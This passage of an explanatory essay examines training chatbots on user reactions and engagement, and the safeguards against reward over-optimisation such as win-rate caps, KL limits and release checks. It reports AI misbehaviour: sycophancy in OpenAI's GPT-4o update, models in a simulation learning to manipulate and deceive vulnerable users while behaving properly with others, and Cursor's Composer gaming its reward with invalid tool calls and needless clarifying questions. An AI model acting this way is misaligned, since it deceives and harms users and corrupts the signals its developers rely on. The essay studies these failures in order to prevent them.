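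OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence, and has added sycophancy tests to its release process. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and a further update that October produced 65% fewer responses that broke OpenAI's mental health guidelines.

Commercial pressure then pushed the other way. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told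 them that the earlier use of such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, although Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

Much of this reporting relies on unnamed employees, and OpenAI's accounts are explanations of its own mistake. But the reporting and OpenAI's accounts agree that the live results were good, that some testers were uneasy, and that the company acted on the live results.

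### Why user reactions make poor training targets

A thumbs-up comes from the person the chatbot is meant to serve, which seems to be an advantage over an annotator's choice. But people react to few messages, and often for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the response. Nie and colleagues found four such biases in Meta's user-signal models.

People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer, because they wait for the answer itself. A model trained on thumbs-ups therefore learns to favour a long, immediate answer over a useful question. People also tend to react when saying goodbye, so the model learns to favour flattery and good wishes. The same habit produced the farewells in Han and colleagues' experiment, which used a different Meta product and a different reaction.

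The other two biases come from the conversation rather than the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions well by recognising the type of use. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns. Both biases make a user-signal model look better at comparing responses than it is. GRPO should remove some of the harm, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

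A target based on hearts rewards unnecessary goodbyes, while one based on whether the user continues may reward responses that leave something unresolved. Meta counted a conversation as continuing if the user wrote again within ten minutes, so a response that completely answers someone's question may count as a failure because it ends the conversation.

Reactions also conflict with safety. Han and colleagues' model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart after being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward. The model was also poor at telling true responses from false ones.

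A policy may even learn to treat some users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

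These were simulations, so they show that the behaviour can arise but not how often it does. A live test would be a poor way to find it. If 2% of users were vulnerable and gave 20% more thumbs-ups, while everyone else's ratings stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by about 0.4%, and the developer would count that as an improvement. Reading 100 random conversations, each from a different person, would include about two vulnerable users on average and none 13% of the time.

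### Rewarding quality instead of clicks

A developer can also try to raise engagement without training on it. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, did this for an Alibaba shopping assistant that suggests questions a customer might ask next. The new product had too few clicks to train a reliable model, and a suggestion can attract clicks even if the assistant can't answer it.

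The team fine-tuned a small model on suggestions that users had clicked, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a different reward. A larger language model scored each suggestion on whether it was answerable, factually sound and informative, and the reward was the product of the three scores. A tempting suggestion about a product that doesn't exist therefore gets little or no reward, even if it scores well on the other two criteria.

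In a live test, the final version increased chat activity by 6.8% and orders by 8.5% compared with a version trained by more basic reinforcement learning. Orders are stronger evidence than clicks because people had to spend money. But the paper gives no confidence intervals for these gains, and the final version wasn't compared with a model trained on clicks, so the test doesn't show that clicks would have been a worse target.

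The claim that quality scores predict live results is based on only three test groups. Even useless scores would put three groups in the right order one time in six.

### Training continuously on live use

Some developers now train on live feedback almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates its coding model Composer. The company collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, trains the model, runs automated tests for serious regressions and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

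Frequent updates keep the feedback close to the policy being trained, which should reduce errors from outdated data. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. A programmer keeping an edit is also a better sign of usefulness than a heart reaction, since bad code tends to cause trouble later.

Composer nevertheless learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool, such as one for reading files, with an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

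Meta's thumbs-up models scored clarifying questions too low, while Cursor's reward led to too many of them. The difference came from how each company counted feedback, and neither outcome is strong evidence of how many questions users wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat successfully in live training, because real users notice when it fails them. That is true if users' dissatisfaction lowers the reward. With the clarifying questions it didn't, and the team found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

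With updates this rapid, a developer could deploy more than 30 versions in seven days, so no single version can have a seven-day live test. The developer can compare a group that gets every update with a group that stays on an old version, but this measures the training process as a whole. If one version is bad, its effect will be mixed with those of the others.

### Whether engagement is worth increasing

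The main argument for optimising engagement is that it records what people choose to do with their own time. Annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' tastes. A developer who overrules users' choices needs some other standard, and users may reasonably object to it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, one user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with the old model were "a measure of success". OpenAI's spokesperson made the more modest argument to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return to a product when it is useful.

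But people can choose something repeatedly and be worse off for it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

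Experiments on sycophancy provide better evidence, because the researchers chose which kind of chatbot each person used. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, and more convinced that they were right. They were also more likely to say they would use it again. Sycophancy therefore raised a measure of engagement while arguably leaving people worse off, although people who say they will return may not do so.

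A fall in engagement can be just as ambiguous. A chatbot reduces conversation depth when it solves a problem in one message instead of five, or when it persuades a distressed user to call a friend. Engagement is most useful for finding obvious failures, such as replies in the wrong language. Developers have to measure users' welfare separately to learn whether a more engaging version is also good for them.

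Serious harm may affect too few people to alter an average. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test with 34,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, but detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million users in each group. Both figures assume that the developer is looking for such signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so an A/B test of any size would not have revealed an increase.

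## Win-rate limits, stopping rules and other safeguards

A warning sign is useful only if a developer has decided beforehand how to respond. After V12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%. Researchers have mostly proposed other limits, such as on how far the policy moves or how much reward it can earn.

### How much selection a 65% win rate represents

The simplest way to raise a win rate is to generate n responses with the old version and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the developer then compares that response with one more from the old version. All n + 1 responses come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the kept response loses only if the extra one is the best of all. The win rate and the KL divergence from the old version are therefore:

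win rate = n / (n + 1)

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers had treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that both formulas are upper bounds, and that they are nearly exact when every individual response is improbable, as in open-ended conversation. The formulas also work for fractional n, so they convert any win rate into an equivalent amount of selection:

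| Win rate | Equivalent n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 65% | 1.86 | 0.16 |
| 66.7% | 2 | 0.19 |
| 70.7% (V12) | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 94.1% | 16 | 1.84 |

Meta's cap allows slightly less selection than keeping the better of two responses. Even V12's win rate is equivalent to keeping the best of 2.4 responses, whereas the simulations by Gao and colleagues selected from thousands. Either Meta's reward model became unreliable after very little selection, or V12 had changed in ways that its win rate didn't measure.

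### What the cap does not limit

A win rate puts a lower limit on how far the policy has moved from the old version but no upper limit, so a low win rate doesn't prove that the policy has stayed close. For a 65% win rate, the minimum KL divergence is about 0.14 nats. Suppose a new version always gives the same response to a prompt, and that response outscores 65% of the old version's responses. Its win rate is 65%, but if the old version would have written that response one time in a billion, the KL divergence is 20.7 nats.

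Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas the divergence for best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Some of that movement doesn't affect the score, so a win rate can't detect it.

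The cap also applies to each release separately. If every release repeats the same selection with the same reward model, the values of n multiply, so two releases at 65% are equivalent to picking the best of 3.4 responses from the original model. Eight are equivalent to picking the best of 141, which gives a win rate of 99.3% against the original. Suppose that 1% of the original's responses have a certain flaw, and that the reward model scores those responses above all others. One release at the cap raises that share to 1.8%, and eight raise it to 76%, although each release has the same acceptable win rate against the one before it. The cap would not prevent this, though retraining the reward model between releases might.

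### Why 65% may not suit another developer

The right amount of selection depends on the reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n is an optimal way to raise the true win rate when n is well chosen, but exploits the reward model's errors when n is too large. They measure those errors by ε, essentially the share of ordinary response pairs that the reward model misorders.

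This measure gives a rough guarantee. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the effect of the errors by at most n:

true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nε

The guarantee is strongest at n = 1/√ε − 1. With an error of 1%, that is the best of 9, where the reward model's win rate is 90% and the true one is at least 81%. With an error of 4%, it is the best of 4, with win rates of 80% and at least 64%. Once the error exceeds about 9%, the formula can't guarantee an improvement for any n. Meta's reward models disagreed with unanimous annotators about 29% of the time, so their accuracy alone doesn't justify any win-rate cap, including 65%. Such reward models still work because real errors are seldom arranged to do the most harm possible. But a developer has to test each reward model to find its safe range, and retraining the model may change that range.

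The win rate also depends on the choice of prompts. On a prompt with only one sensible answer, both versions give the same response and the win rate is 50%. If half the prompts are like this and the new version wins 80% of the time on the rest, the overall win rate is 65%. The same cap then allows the equivalent of best-of-four on the prompts with more than one sensible answer.

The win rate also depends on which reward model scores the comparisons. If a second reward model agrees with the first on 80% of comparisons, regardless of which version the first prefers, a 65% win rate under the first becomes 59% under the second. A weak predecessor also raises any candidate's win rate, and V13's language fault probably raised V14's.

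### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL budget stops training once the policy has moved a fixed number of nats from its reference. Under the more common KL penalty, with weight β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to:

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

A one-point higher score makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to another when the penalty coefficient β is 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. If retraining doubles the spread of a reward model's scores, the developer has to double β to get the same effect, so a value that was safe in one round may be too low in the next.

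Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A stronger penalty can keep a run from over-optimising the proxy reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward but increased the win rate as judged by a separate language model.

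A limit on KL distance also restricts good changes. For example, raising the share of Spanish prompts answered in the right language from V13's 58% to V14's 92% requires a distance of at least 0.29 nats, more than best-of-two sampling produces.

KL divergence is also a poor guide to which responses have become more common. A developer can reach a 65% win rate by discarding the lowest-scoring 30% of responses and keeping the rest in their original proportions. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, this gives a KL divergence of 0.36 nats, over twice that of best-of-n selection with the same win rate. But it makes the highest-scoring responses only 1.4 times as likely, while best-of-n makes them up to 1.86 times as likely. If the main danger is a few badly overrated responses, discarding the lowest-scoring ones is safer, despite the higher KL divergence.

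Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, limit which responses the policy can produce instead of how far it can move from its starting model. They train the reward model to predict both the score and the next token in its training data. A response is *unsupported* if it contains a token that the model's predictions rule out at that point. In their simulation, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones.

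The method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and doesn't change the values of other tokens. It targets unfamiliar responses more precisely than a KL penalty does, but it can't correct a reward model that overrates something familiar, such as flattery. It would also penalise a useful new behaviour until annotators had compared examples of it. Since language models give every token some probability, the developer has to decide how improbable a token must be to count as unsupported.

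### Stopping at a held-out peak

A developer can save checkpoints during training instead of fixing a distance. The developer scores each checkpoint with a held-out reward model or human judges and releases the best. Training stops when the score hasn't improved for a set number of checks. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the limit is two checks without improvement, training stops at the fifth checkpoint and the developer releases the third.

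How well this works depends on how many errors the two reward models share. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaked at 1.79. Suppose the held-out score follows the same formula but with a β of 0.35, because it misses some of the errors. It then peaks at d = 6.4, after the gold score has fallen only slightly, to 1.65. With a β of 0.3, it peaks at d = 10.3, by which point the gold score has fallen to 0.69.

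Noise makes it hard to tell when the win rate peaks. Fu and colleagues evaluated ten checkpoints per method on 256 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 5 points too high on average, so the best-looking checkpoint needs to be measured again on new prompts.

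### Ceilings and targets for each reward

Many developers combine several rewards, and each may stop being useful at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the level at which more of a reward starts to reduce true quality its *proxy point*. Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring every reward to reach its proxy point:

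minimise KL(π‖π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every reward i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average reward of type i, and θᵢ is that reward's proxy point. Training adjusts a weight for each reward. If a reward is below its proxy point, its weight rises. If the reward overshoots, its weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down.

The team tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. The team used an average of other automatic text measures as a proxy for true quality.

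Training towards the targets gave better results than ordinary PPO and held up better when the team trained for three times as long. The version most like Meta's cap did less well. It maximised the combined reward and only required each component to stay at or below its proxy point, and the team thinks the conflict between the two requirements made training unstable.

The targets have to be fairly accurate, since setting them 10% too low or too high reduced final quality. The team needed ten training runs to find them, and because the two rewards were correlated, the right target for one depended on the other. A faster method adjusted the targets during a single run of twice the usual length, but it sometimes settled on a local optimum. Both methods require some measurements of true quality, which for a chatbot means asking people during training.

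According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the usual way of adjusting the weights in constrained methods guarantees that the policy meets its constraints only on average over training, so the single policy a developer releases may still violate them. The paper instead adds a fixed penalty that applies only when a cost exceeds its limit.

Constraints can also set lower limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses its thresholds as minimum requirements for the secondary objectives. A lower limit on safety would stop training from trading safety for engagement, but it wouldn't stop the policy from exploiting the engagement reward, so a developer worried about both needs an upper limit as well.

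### Making high scores worth less

A developer can also change the reward so that very high scores bring little extra benefit. The crudest version is a ceiling, min(r, 5) for example, which makes every score above 5 count as 5. Fu and colleagues found that lower ceilings reduced overoptimisation. They propose a smoother function called *preference as reward*:

reward used in training = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

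Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, written by the starting policy. The result is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model would prefer the new response to the reference. Raising a response's score from equal to the reference's to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01, so training does little to push the policy toward extreme scores.

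The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model by PPO for one pass through the data and compared each resulting policy with the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, using another language model as judge and correcting for length. The policy trained on the ordinary reward had a win rate of 0.1%. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum raised the win rate to 67.0%, and preference as reward raised it to 70.8%.

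Those figures overstate the benefit because the team compared final checkpoints, and the ordinary policy had collapsed by the end of training. The best checkpoints from each run differed much less. The main advantage of preference as reward is that quality stays high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The training reward also levelled off while quality was still high, which gives a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. But a reward model that gives flattery much higher scores will still score it higher after the change, so a plateau doesn't prove that the policy is good.

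The method needs at least one reference response per prompt, which adds little overhead. It may do little with GRPO, which Meta used in its later versions. Fu and colleagues found a smaller effect with GRPO and suggest that much of the benefit comes from stabilising the model that PPO uses to estimate expected scores. GRPO has no such model.

GRPO's rescaling may be another reason. If four responses score 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points above the reference, the new rewards differ by at most 0.014. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, which restores those differences to nearly full size. The change has no effect in rejection sampling, because it leaves the ranking of the responses the same.

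### Safeguards outside the training objective

Meta now uses user-signal models only to rank candidate responses. This is safer than using them in reinforcement learning because ranking can choose only among responses that existing models already write. Ranking alone doesn't explain the win rates below 70% that Nie and colleagues attribute to it, since keeping the best of three responses can give a win rate of up to 75% when measured by the score used to choose them. Meta's rates probably stayed lower because the user-signal scores were only part of the ranking and the selected responses were only part of the fine-tuning data.

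Comparing each candidate with both the latest version and a fixed older one guards against slow drift. If each of five releases really beats its predecessor in 52% of human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the fifth should beat the original about 60% of the time. Confirming that 60% win rate takes only about 200 comparisons, compared with about 4,900 for a single step of 52%.

A long-running *holdback group*, a random share of users who stay on an old version, does the same for live metrics. If breadth varies among users as in the earlier example, a holdback of 10,000 people is enough to detect a lasting difference of about 3%, and 100,000 people about 1%. Users in the group miss any improvements in the new versions. If those versions raise activity by 10%, holding back 1% of users reduces total activity by 0.1%. The group should still get urgent safety fixes, even though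 they make the comparison less clean.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad version while the developer is still measuring it. A test with about 6,300 users in each group can detect a 5% fall in breadth, so the developer of a large product can check for serious damage before releasing the version to the usual 10% of users. The developer should write down beforehand what result will stop the rollout, because a team that has spent weeks on a version will be tempted to explain away a bad number.

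To roll back quickly, the developer has to keep the old version ready to run. The developer also has to keep the two versions' conversations separate, so that a withdrawn version's habits don't enter the next round's training prompts.

### A release check applied to three versions

These measures work better together if a mild warning leads to more testing and only a serious one stops the release. The following check uses illustrative cut-offs:

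- If the user win rate is above 65%, collect human comparisons and begin the live test with a smaller group.
- If the user win rate is more than 15 points above the internal one, hold the release until someone has found the cause.
- If people prefer the old version, hold the release.
- If average length changes by more than 20%, or the share of responses with lists by more than 5 points, read a sample and recalculate the win rate on matched pairs.
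- After the live test, release the version to everyone only if breadth or depth rose significantly and neither fell significantly.

A missing result should count as a reason to wait. Nie and colleagues describe a similar principle in Meta's system, which automatically rejects new characters that fail any required safety rule.

Meta published no human comparisons after launch, so the table gives the human win rate that the earlier formula predicts at 60% agreement. A measured win rate should roughly match this prediction.

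| Check | V11 | V12 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User win rate | 66.5%: test more | 70.7%: test more | 68.1%: test more |
| Gap between user and internal win rates | 2.8 points: pass | 27.0 points: hold | 10.8 points: pass |
| Expected human win rate | 53.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% |
| Change in length | +12%: pass | −1%: pass | −5%: pass |
| Change in share with lists | +1.6 points: pass | +2.3 points: pass | unknown |
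| Live lift in breadth and depth | +4.5%, +18.2%: release | +0.05%, −2.9%: stop | +8.8%, +11.2%: release |

The check holds back V12 before any user sees it, though the live test would also have stopped it. V11 and V14 pass if the missing results are satisfactory. The style counts don't change any of these outcomes.

At the 65% level, two of the three alarms are false. Under this check, each false alarm requires about 1,500 to 1,800 human comparisons for an 80% chance of confirming the expected preference. If the extra testing delayed V11 and V14 by a week each, Meta would lose about 0.25% of a year's active days.

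A strict cap would lose much more. Suppose Meta had blocked V11 and V14 and obtained the same gains only with the next release, 31 and 39 days later. If the first-week lifts had lasted, the delays would have reduced breadth over a year by about 1.3% and depth by about 2.7%. Blocking V12 would have saved at most 0.3% of a year's depth, even if everyone would otherwise have used V12 for the 41 days until V13. On these figures, the strict cap loses about eight times as much depth as it saves. The real loss might be smaller, because Meta could have released earlier checkpoints of V11 and V14 with win rates below 65% and kept part of the gain.

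The 15-point limit on the gap gives no false alarms among these releases. But a 10-point limit would also have held back V14, and a delay until the next release would have lost 0.9% of a year's breadth.

The check can also miss failures. V8 raises none of the early warnings, and only the live test shows that it brought no significant gain. Even the live test would probably not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, so failing a test for sycophancy or other harm has to be enough to block a release, however good the engagement figures are.
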